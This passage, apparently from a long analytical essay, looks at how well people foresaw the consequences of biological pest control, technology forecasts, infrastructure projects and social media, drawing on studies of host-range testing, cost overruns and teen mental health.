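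Hinz and colleagues believe that people would have noticed any major damage, at least in the countries most active in weed control. I find this fairly convincing for plants, which stay where they are, but less so for insects. The Compsilura fly had been in New England, one of the best-studied places in the world, for more than ninety years before anyone published a field experiment showing how badly it affected giant silk moths.

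There appears to be no worldwide figure for how many agents released against insects were checked, and Hajek and colleagues say only that proper evaluation has "seldom been done". They cite two regional counts. Of 313 parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it) introduced to North America, 16% sometimes attacked a species that was not the target. In Hawaii, 22% of 243 agents did. Yet of more than 2,000 agents released worldwide against insects and their relatives, a review found measured harm to native wildlife from only eight, or 0.4%. This is half the rate for weed agents, even though people tested weed agents much earlier and more thoroughly. The rate for insect agents is probably lower because fewer people have looked for harm, not because the agents are safer.

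These worldwide counts include only insects, so a base rate taken from the databases omits the cane toad and the wolfsnail, two of the worst disasters.

### How biologists test an agent

Biologists use host-range testing to predict, before they release an agent, what else it will eat. For an agent meant to control a weed, they first search the literature and survey the agent's home region for every plant it lives on. They then draw up a list of plants to test, starting with the weed's closest relatives and working outwards to more distant ones, because a specialised insect usually depends on chemicals that related plants share. They also add crops and rare native species.

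The next stage takes place in quarantine. In a no-choice test, biologists cage the insect with a single plant species and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces healthy young. In a choice test, the cage also contains the weed. Biologists sometimes follow up with open-field trials. A regulator then decides whether to allow the release. The biologists should release only the population they tested, because insects of the same species from different places can prefer different plants.

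Both kinds of cage test can mislead. Biologists gave the broom seed beetle only choice tests before its release in New Zealand, and it appeared safe. But the beetle is sometimes active when broom has no suitable pods, and without that choice it attacked tree lucerne, a useful shrub. Cages can also exaggerate the danger. In South Africa, a leaf beetle ate aubergines in the laboratory, but surveys in its home region had never found it to be an aubergine pest. Officials allowed its release, and it now heavily damages its target weed. The only recorded attack on aubergines was in one private patch.

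Hinz and colleagues compared the tests with what happened afterwards. They divided the attacks by agent and type into 132 cases and judged 70 (53%) to have been "predicted/predictable", although in 21 of the 70, people had underestimated the extent of the attack. Of the 62 cases that could not have been predicted from the evidence available, 58 involved untested plants. In the other four, biologists had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe, but these four attacks did no serious harm.

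The tests have a good record, though not quite as good as it sounds. "Predictable" is a judgement made in hindsight. Hinz and colleagues also describe the four false assurances as less than 1% of all releases, but most early releases involved little or no testing that could have given a false assurance. A proper error rate would divide the false assurances by the number of plants that tests had declared safe, but nobody has published that number. The clearer finding is that tests fail mostly because people leave plants off the test list. Untested plants accounted for 54% of the attacks between 1961 and 1990, but only 16% after 1990.

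Insect agents are harder to test because how closely species are related is a poorer guide to which ones a parasitoid will attack. Wright (2017) found that risk assessments predicted reasonably well when there was full information from the agent's place of origin, and poorly when there was little.

### Damage that people knew about and accepted

Biologists had reason to expect some of the worst damage. In the 1960s, they considered releasing a European weevil to control foreign thistles on North American rangeland. Surveys in Europe had found the weevil on several kinds of thistle. Before the release, they tested only one native American species from the main group at risk, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. The tests were meant to protect crops, and few people at the time placed much value on native thistles. The weevil has since reduced the numbers of at least one native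 species and threatens a rare one. In de Zwart's terms, this is closer to a permitted outcome than to a surprise, since it was mostly people's values that changed afterwards.

Host-range tests show what a control agent eats, so they can't detect harm that arises when other animals eat the agent. Two species of gall fly released against spotted knapweed, a rangeland weed, attack almost nothing else. But they became extremely common without getting rid of the weed, and deer mice ate the larvae and multiplied. Deer mice also eat native seeds and can carry a hantavirus that is dangerous to people. Suckling and Sforza regard the wider damage as unproven and expect it to fade if the knapweed declines.

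### Which base rate to use

Biological control agents have become more specialised. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) classified 158 species of parasitoid by how wide a range of insects they attack.

| Range of insects attacked | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
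| A whole family or more | 50% | 40% | 12% |

There was too little information to tell for another 11% to 12% in each decade. These figures measure diet, not damage, and an agent with a narrow diet can still do harm. Taylor and Snyder suggest that an agent that is almost a specialist may harm only a few species but harm them badly, because the pest keeps the agent's numbers high. The thistle weevil fits that description.

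Hinz and colleagues can't tell whether better tests or stricter regulators caused the falling rate among weed agents. Harms from recent agents, like those from recent drugs, have also had less time to appear. But the drop in sustained attack is large, and it came after biologists began testing agents on the weed's close relatives and then on the receiving country's native plants, so I think the rules probably caused much of it.

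A single base rate for biological control would therefore be misleading. Someone assessing a new weed agent in 1960 should have put the chance of sustained attack on another plant at about 12%, while about 1% is a better starting point for an agent released under the rules of the 1990s. These weed-agent figures would have helped little in assessing the release of a toad. The lower rate also holds only where the rules apply. American testing requirements did not protect Florida's cacti, because the moth that attacks them came from islands where its release was legal.

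## How well formal assessments and project appraisals foresaw effects

Host-range tests forecast what an insect will eat, and biologists later checked many of these forecasts against the insects' actual diets. Governments have also commissioned forecasts of how new technologies would affect society, and of the costs and benefits of dams, railways and other large projects. The technology forecasts are often too vague to score. Project appraisals give figures for both costs and benefits, so researchers can check whether the surprises were mostly in the costs or the benefits, but those who have checked disagree.

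### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. Congress created its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA's job was to give early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms.

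OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes how the agency made its assessments. Usually a committee chairman asked for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to go ahead. OTA's staff then spent one to two years on the research and writing, and hired outsiders for some of the data analysis and case studies. A panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA chose panellists with different views and did not try to make them agree. After a further review by outside experts, the board authorised the report's release.

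OTA produced about 750 reports and papers before Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Critics said that it was slow, costly and sometimes biased, and that it duplicated other agencies' work. They also thought it was inconsistent in identifying the ethical and social implications of technology, the only one of these complaints that concerns foresight. Nobody seems to have scored OTA's predictions systematically, but one is easy to check. In 1982, OTA expected electronic mail to make ordinary post decline during the 1990s. American post volume kept growing until 2006, so OTA foresaw the decline but expected it too early.

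Assessments can be judged by their effect on decisions as well as by their accuracy. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, the warnings about the year 2000 computer problem may have succeeded even though little went wrong.

### Scoring old forecasts

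In the 1970s scholars began to assess some older technologies in retrospect. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early predictions about the telephone with what happened. Some were excellent. In 1878, when most customers leased telephones in pairs, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would one day connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. Pool thought the best forecasters understood both the technology and how to make money from it. He also found that the telephone had contradictory effects. It made skyscrapers practical, because offices no longer needed messengers running up and down, but it also helped firms leave the city centre.

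The historian Joel Tarr and his colleagues studied American sewers in a similar way. In the nineteenth century, cities piped in clean water, households used far more of it, and their cesspools overflowed. The cities then built sewers that emptied into rivers, partly because many engineers believed that running water purified itself. The sewers made the cities that built them cleaner, but typhoid increased in cities downstream that drank from the same rivers, until they began to filter and chlorinate their water in the early twentieth century.

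These studies of individual technologies don't show how often predictions were right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a wide range of predictions by Americans with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did hardly better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so people may foresee an invention and still be wrong about what it will do.

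The best-known list of forecasts that was later scored comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%.

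Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them very overconfident. He accepts that their wording is ambiguous. Many of the forecasts are ambiguous too, and the judges found it hard to agree, for instance, on whether "new techniques for keeping physically fit" had arrived.

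In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported better results for forecasts of military technology. They scored predictions from the 1990s about weapons and equipment for around 2020 and judged their accuracy quite high. Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, and they had also done better than the rest in Albright's study.

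None of this shows whether unforeseen effects are mostly harmful. Every item on Kahn and Wiener's list is a prediction that something will arrive, so the misses are all things that didn't. Most were things people wanted, such as cheap missile defence, though few people regret that nuclear explosives are not used for mining, which was also on the list. The list therefore shows that futurists were too hopeful about inventions, but not which effects of those inventions they overlooked.

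The hit rate also leaves out effects that nobody predicted. Suppose a committee predicts ten effects of a new technology and eight of them occur, but the technology has forty effects in all. The committee's hit rate is 80%, but it missed 32 of the 40 effects. A researcher counting unanticipated consequences has to start from the forty effects, not the ten predictions.

### Environmental impact statements

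Since 1970 American law has required federal agencies to publish a forecast, called an environmental impact statement, before starting projects that could significantly affect the environment. In the 1980s Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 of these statements. Fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened, but few were clearly wrong, because most were too vague to be disproved. A forecast of "some effect on fish", for example, is unlikely to be wrong but is of little use to anyone deciding whether to build.

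Ralf Buckley's Australian audit, published in 1991, is more useful here because it separated impacts that were worse than predicted from those that were not. Buckley took numerical predictions that someone had later tested by measurement and scored how close the measured impact came to the predicted one, with 100% for an exact match. The average was 44%. Predictions were less accurate when the impact was worse than predicted, averaging 33%, than when it was as bad as predicted or milder, averaging 53%. These predictions may not be typical, since they were ones that someone had chosen to monitor.

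### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why even a good assessment may not help. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Rosenberg's recommendation to commit to technologies in stages was similar.

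CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma better than the second, because governments acted fairly soon after chemists explained the danger. Leaded petrol fits neither half well, since Clark's warning came while it was still easy to change course. How hard it is to change course late also varies a great deal. Withdrawing a drug is far easier than removing an established insect.

Large construction projects are an extreme case. Engineers often can't tell what a tunnel will cost until they have dug through the rock, and by then the government has spent too much to stop easily. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this could be a good thing.

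### The Hiding Hand

For *Development Projects Observed* (1967), Hirschman studied 11 projects financed by the World Bank. One was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which was designed to make pulp from nearby bamboo. As Flyvbjerg recounts in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), 85% of the bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other regions, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. This cost more than the original plan, but the mill survived and employed thousands of people. Hirschman argued that if the planners had known about the bamboo, they would probably never have built the mill.

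Hirschman drew a general principle from such cases. Planners underestimate both how difficult a project will be and their own ability to solve problems. The two errors roughly cancel, so ignorance leads people to start worthwhile projects that would otherwise have frightened them off. He called this the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he was right, unforeseen costs should usually come with unforeseen benefits of at least the same size. He knew of exceptions, including bankruptcies and "white elephants", but thought the principle typically held.

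Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, objects that Hirschman chose his cases by their outcome. Studying mainly projects that overcame their difficulties will make people look good at overcoming difficulties. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the opposite pattern the Malevolent Hiding Hand, in which planners underestimate the difficulties and overestimate their ability to deal with them, so the project costs too much and delivers too little.

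### Flyvbjerg's 2,062 projects

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared the actual costs and benefits of 2,062 bridges, dams, railways and other public projects with the estimates made when governments decided to build them. The projects were built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. On average, dams cost 85% more than estimated, railways 40% more and roads 24% more. Railways also attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast.

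Only 327 of the projects had data on both costs and benefits. In about 80% of cases, a benefit overrun did not make up for the cost overrun. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% higher than planned but benefits were 90% higher. Flyvbjerg and Bester also found that a few great successes did not make up for the many disappointments. The forecasts had not improved over the 86 years of data.

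The results for benefits are better than those for costs. Benefits averaged 94% of the forecast across all types of project, which Flyvbjerg and Bester say could be called "surprisingly good". Bridges, buildings, power plants and roads came fairly close to their forecasts on average. The large shortfalls were in railways and rapid bus systems.

Flyvbjerg and Bester blame optimism bias, the tendency to expect a plan to go better than similar plans have gone. The head of one infrastructure company told them that his high-speed railway had gone over budget because of delays, unexpected rock and inflation. They replied that delays, difficult rock and inflation are normal on such projects and that he was wrong to assume he would avoid them. The particular fault in the rock may have been a surprise, but anyone who looked at previous tunnels could have predicted a problem of that kind. They propose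 estimating the overrun from a reference class of past projects and adding it to the budget, as Britain and Denmark now require.

Another proposed explanation is strategic misrepresentation, which means lying about the estimate to win approval. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote about a bus and rail terminal that was about $300 million over budget: "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved." The people who made the decision expected this kind of overrun, so it is not an unanticipated consequence. Nobody knows how many of the 2,062 overruns were of this kind.

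Some projects would disappoint even if every estimate were honest. Suppose that 100 proposed railways would each exactly break even, and that honest forecasters overvalue half of them by $10 million and undervalue the other half by the same amount. The government builds the 50 that look profitable, and all of them fall $10 million short of their forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this problem and say that it is sometimes impossible to correct, because a railway that was never built has no outcome to record. But they also suspect that badly managed projects are less likely to release their figures, which would make the study's results too favourable.

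### Replies from the World Bank's projects

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of testing a straw man version of Hirschman's idea. Flyvbjerg measured benefits in the first year of use, or the nearest year available, which Ika said left out the rest of a project's life, its unintended effects and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman. Ika instead looked for World Bank projects that went badly during construction but succeeded in the end. Of 161 projects, 13% (about 21) fitted this description, while 3.1% (five) went badly and then failed. Most projects did neither. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, also thought that Flyvbjerg had dismissed the idea too quickly, though he conceded that Hirschman had argued for it poorly.

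Flyvbjerg and Bester defend using first-year figures because, where they have data for later years, projects that start below their forecast usually stay below it. Five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and twenty years after opening it still hadn't reached that forecast. This defense is good for railways but less convincing for a dam, which may produce electricity for decades while the price of the alternatives changes.

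Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023), measured benefits over a 40-year life. They studied 43 dams and valued the electricity at what it would have cost to build and run fossil-fuel plants instead. They then calculated each dam's net present value, which is its benefits minus its costs, with later years counting for less:

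Net present value = Σ (benefitₜ − costₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

A dam counted as a case of Hirschman's Hiding Hand if it went more than 10% over budget but still had a positive net present value. Of the 43 dams, 14 (33%) met this definition, and they were worth $11.26 billion in total. Another nine (21%) went over budget and had a negative value. Their losses totaled $2.34 billion, three-quarters of it from Colombia's Guavio dam. The other 20 dams had no serious overrun.

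A positive value is weaker evidence for Hirschman than it appears, because it doesn't mean that the benefits were a surprise. A dam that everyone expected to be very profitable can go far over budget, deliver only the planned benefits, and still be worth building. Five of the 14 successes had no significant benefit overrun, and they account for about 40% of the $11.26 billion. Much of that gain was therefore part of the original plan and need not have depended on the planners' ingenuity.

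Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins publish figures for each dam, which also makes it possible to apply Flyvbjerg's test. Of the 23 dams that went seriously over budget, only seven had benefits that exceeded the forecast by a larger percentage than the costs did. In the other 16, or 70%, benefits did not make up for the overrun, which is not far from Flyvbjerg's 80%. Most of the disagreement over these dams therefore comes from the definition of success, and the two dams below show how much that definition matters.

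| Test | La Higuera, Chile | Itumbiara, Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Did benefits exceed the forecast by a larger percentage than costs? | No: benefits 56%, costs 81% | No: benefits 10% at most, costs 51% |
| Was the net value higher than forecast? | Yes: $167 million instead of $134 million | No: $2.4 billion instead of at least $2.7 billion |
| Were lifetime benefits greater than costs? | Yes | Yes |

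La Higuera fails the first test because its expected benefits were much larger than its expected costs, so a smaller percentage change in benefits amounted to more money than a larger percentage change in costs. The second test suits our purpose best because it shows whether the surprises added to the project's value or reduced it. The third shows only whether the dam was worth building.

### Returns before and after construction

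*Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026), a working paper, applies something close to the second test to a much larger sample of 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. These banks estimate each project's economic rate of return before approving it, and again about a year after completion. The rate of return is the discount rate at which the project's net present value is zero, so a higher rate means a better project.

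On average, the good and bad surprises nearly cancelled out. The average return on the World Bank's road projects was estimated at 35.6% before construction and 37.6% afterwards. For its railways, ports, waterways and airports, it went from 29.9% to 29.0%. No change in any bank's average was statistically significant. Costs were about 11% over the estimate, but traffic was also slightly higher than forecast, which is roughly the offset that Hirschman described. But about 64% of the World Bank's non-road projects fell short of their expected return, and 8% lost money for society as a whole.

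Parra López attributes the contrast with Flyvbjerg's findings to who does the appraisal. A national ministry often proposes a railway, pays for it and judges whether it is worthwhile, so it has a reason to exaggerate. With the development banks, the borrowing country proposes and builds the project, while the bank appraises it and must publish a review afterwards. Ordinary optimism should affect the banks' staff too, so Parra López concludes that the bias found in other studies is mostly strategic. He also cites a French review in which 10 of 13 projects returned less than expected and five lost money.

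This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of projects also differ in other ways. For example, the banks rarely finance high-speed railways, which are especially likely to go over budget. The banks' second estimate is also provisional, because a road that has been open for a year has most of its traffic still to come. A project that costs more than planned should usually have a lower return, but in this sample cost overruns had almost no relation to the change in returns. Parra López thinks this needs more research, and the figures deserve some caution until someone explains it.

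### Effects outside the appraisal

The same set of projects can thus show mostly bad surprises or mostly good ones, depending on whether we count percentages, money or lifetime value. All of these measures compare the expected size of an effect with its actual size, so they usually leave out effects that nobody thought to include in the appraisal. If planners forecast 10,000 passengers and 6,000 turn up, for example, the comparison shows that they misjudged the size of an effect they had foreseen.

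Leaving out effects that are hard to value can hide benefits as well as harms. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins omit irrigation, flood control and lower carbon emissions for this reason, and for costs, they count the capital spent on the dam. They list Guatemala's Chixoy dam with a loss of $57 million. That figure excludes the deaths in 1982, when soldiers and militiamen killed hundreds of people from Río Negro, a village that had resisted leaving its land for the reservoir.

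## Social media: scoring a case while the evidence is disputed

Nobody wrote an appraisal of Facebook before it opened to Harvard students in February 2004. The share of American adults using some form of social media then rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association. We know roughly how much harm leaded petrol and CFCs did, but researchers still disagree about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, which is the main charge against it.

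### What people expected

In a 2005 interview, Mark Zuckerberg talked about building Facebook into a good online directory for colleges. Other people had already made much bolder predictions about the internet, as Orben (2020) notes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. Optimists expected it to inform children and reduce social inequality, while pessimists expected violent content and child exploitation.

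Several of today's alleged harms appear in these early warnings. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that among 169 people in Pittsburgh who had recently gone online, the heavier users became slightly lonelier and more depressed, though the effect had mostly disappeared by the follow-up. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that people would use the internet to avoid opposing views. In 2006 the US House of Representatives, worried about sexual predators, voted to make schools and libraries block social networks, but the bill never became law. American paediatricians were warning of "Facebook depression" by 2011.

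Nobody seems to have predicted that girls in early puberty might be the most vulnerable, or that criminals would blackmail teenagers over sexual images on the scale they now do. As with Rogers's worries about data banks, whether the harms were foreseen therefore depends on how closely a prediction has to match what happened.

It also depends on whose foresight counts. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its creators had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology: "And we did it anyway." The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch quote this as an admission in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). But Parker was describing his intentions more than a decade later, and such accounts can be rationalizations, as Merton illustrated with the fallen horseman.

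Dated documents are better evidence. In 2020 Facebook, now called Meta, asked a random group of users to leave the platform for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Haidt and Rausch, internal documents show that Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by bad publicity. The objection suited Meta but had some merit, because people who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do. Still, if the harm is real, since at least 2020 it has been closer to one Meta permitted than to one it failed to anticipate.

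### The case that social media harmed teenagers

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge begin their case with timing. Haidt argues in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* that teenagers' mental health began to worsen around 2012 in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Twenge pointed out that the share of Americans who owned a smartphone reached half at about that time. A purely American cause, such as school shootings, can't explain a decline in five countries. An international survey of 15-year-olds also found that loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

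Social media could plausibly harm teenagers in several ways. Phones take time from sleep and from seeing friends, and teenagers compare themselves with carefully chosen pictures of other people. Once most of a class is online, even those who stay off see less of their friends. Haidt and Rausch think the effects are worst during puberty, and cite a study that found the strongest link between social media use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

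In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Some American studies that followed the same children for years found that social media use rose before depression did.

### The case for doubt

In *The great rewiring*, a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that his claim of an epidemic caused by technology "is not supported by science". She and Michaeline Jensen had reviewed about 40 studies and found a small, inconsistent link, according to The Week's *The truth about tweens and screens*. Odgers thinks teenagers who already have problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch accept that this sometimes happens but deny that it explains the whole link.

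Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing among more than 350,000 teenagers. Eating potatoes was linked to wellbeing nearly as strongly, according to Future's *Amy Orben wanted to answer a very modern question*. But the figure covers all digital technology and general wellbeing, and Haidt and Rausch object that such averages hide stronger links between social media and depression in girls.

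The two sides also describe similar numbers in different ways. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users of social media. Fifty of them are depressed, or 20%, compared with 75 of the other 750, or 10%. Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains only 1.7% of the variation in who is depressed. Most of the heavy users are not depressed, and the other teenagers account for most of the depression cases. Neither statistic shows why depression is more common among heavy users.

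Sceptics also point to regions outside North America and Western Europe, where young people have not become less happy relative to adults even though social media is just as common, according to Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report. In a sample of 47 countries, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as going from high to low social media use (Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026*). That is also a correlation, and social media might itself weaken belonging.

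Some of the recorded rise in mental illness may come from better detection. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that changes in screening and record-keeping explained part of the increase in suicide-related hospital visits by children in New Jersey. But suicides among young Americans also rose, which screening can't explain.

Expert bodies have not settled the matter. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports. The reports reached different conclusions, and less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

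### What the experiments found

Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which gave economists a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. If depression rose by three percentage points at a college that had just got Facebook and by one point at a college still waiting for it, their method would attribute the two-point difference to Facebook. The method assumes that depression would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

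The study's estimate was also about two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was largest among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus. Under "relatively strong assumptions", in the paper's words, Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, so its effect then may differ from that of Instagram or TikTok now.

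Other researchers have paid people to leave social media temporarily. Hunt Allcott and colleagues published the first large experiment of this kind in 2020. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much bigger one. The researchers offered some users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and others $25 to stay away for only the first week.

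The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. For comparison, the average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations.

| Study | What it compared | Effect on mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges before and after Facebook arrived | 0.085 worse with Facebook |
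| Allcott's 2018 experiment | About 1,700 adults; four weeks off Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott's 2020 experiment, Facebook | 19,857 adults; five extra weeks off | 0.060 better |
| Allcott's 2020 experiment, Instagram | 15,585 adults; five extra weeks off | 0.041 better |
| Chris Ferguson's review | 27 experiments | 0.088 better, but possibly zero |
| Review by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) | 32 trials with 5,544 people | Depression 0.19 better, anxiety 0.28 |

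The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. It seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which would fit Haidt's theory, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The two reviews disagree partly because Ferguson included very short breaks. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones made them feel better. Depression and anxiety also fell in a small 2025 trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, among those asked to cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks, compared with those who carried on as usual.

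Even so, the 2020 experiment deserves more weight than the Burnell average, because it had more than six times as many participants as all 32 trials combined, and small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. The choice greatly changes the estimated effect on depression. Haidt and Rausch calculate that an improvement of 0.22, Burnell's figure for general wellbeing, would reduce clinical depression by about a third. They assume that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone improves equally, so the share of people below the threshold for depression falls from 7.7% to 5.0%. With an improvement of 0.06, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 11%.

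These experiments could also miss much of the harm. Most participants were adults, often college students, so the results can't show what years of use during puberty do. People in the 2020 experiment moved most of the time they saved to other apps. When one person leaves, their friends also stay online, so the experiments don't measure the effect of a whole community using social media. The Facebook rollout is better evidence of what happens when a whole community joins, and the average effect there was also fairly small.

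In the 2020 experiments, most political effects were close to zero. Leaving Facebook or Instagram barely changed turnout or hostility between the parties. In related experiments, polarisation did not measurably fall when feeds showed posts in chronological order or when they contained about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. In 2018, however, people who left Facebook became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news. Meta helped to run the 2020 studies but could not block publication. Critics have noted that it was also changing its algorithms around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison may have been unusual.

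### What users say it is worth

In a Pew survey, 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 63% said it gave them a creative outlet. Fewer, 25% of girls and 14% of boys, said it harmed their mental health.

Economists measure the benefit of a product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In the 2018 experiment, the median user wanted about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. That suggests a large benefit from a free product, but it is the amount a user wants for leaving while everyone else stays on Facebook.

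In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about leaving a platform alone and leaving along with most of their campus. To leave alone for a month, students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most of their campus left too, they would on average have paid for it to happen. More than half would have preferred a world without either platform. A student who leaves alone may miss invitations, but if everyone leaves, the invitations go out some other way. Part of the $100 is therefore compensation for being left out, and it would be wrong to count all of it as a benefit.

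### Australia's law and the American verdicts

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children. After three months, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using at least one restricted platform had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5% (Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership*, 2026). About half of those who kept their accounts said nobody had checked their age. A smaller study of 408 adolescents, published in the *British Medical Journal*, found that over 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026).

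These results show that the platforms have hardly enforced the law, but not yet whether leaving social media helps teenagers. If quitting improved a child's mental health by 0.2 standard deviations but only 4.4% of children quit, the national average would improve by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Proper enforcement would be more informative, because whole groups of friends would leave at once.

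In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that harmed a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. The companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and in June the judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)).

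The Los Angeles jury had to decide what probably happened to one person, whose lawyers had brought her case because it was a strong one, so the verdict doesn't measure how social media affects teenagers in general. More than 1,500 similar cases are waiting, but that count doesn't show what share of teenage users were harmed. The trials are more useful for the company documents they make public, as the tobacco lawsuits were.

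A government may reasonably act before the evidence is conclusive, so a law is not a measurement of harm. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *The great rewiring* (2024), Odgers herself says the platforms need considerable reform because young people spend so much time on them.

### Is it just another panic?

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben uses this example to introduce her cycle of technology panics, which has four stages. People worry about what a new technology is doing to children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the public starts to worry about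 that instead.

The cycle is a good reason not to treat alarm alone as evidence of harm, but a recurring alarm can still be right. People had warned about lead for centuries before anyone put it in petrol. Orben quotes a 1935 list of earlier inventions that had frightened parents, which includes the car. Car crashes later became the leading cause of death among American teenagers for decades, though parents in 1935 may have feared other dangers. We also tend to call an alarm a panic only once we think it was false, so a list of past panics will make new warnings look less reliable than they are.

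Young users' own complaints are better evidence than parents' observations that this alarm differs from earlier ones. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people usually worry less about technologies they have experienced themselves, yet nearly half of the young American adults in Haidt and Rausch's survey wished TikTok had never existed. Haidt and Rausch argue that this alarm is different because parents can see their own children change, whereas the comic-book panic of the 1950s came from headlines. That argument is not very persuasive, since Preston had examined hundreds of children herself.

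Orben does not treat the cycle as proof that social media is safe. The University of Cambridge reports that she has since argued that research on digital harms moves too slowly to hold companies to account.

### Two versions of the table

Neither side has filled in this table, but their published arguments suggest what they would put.

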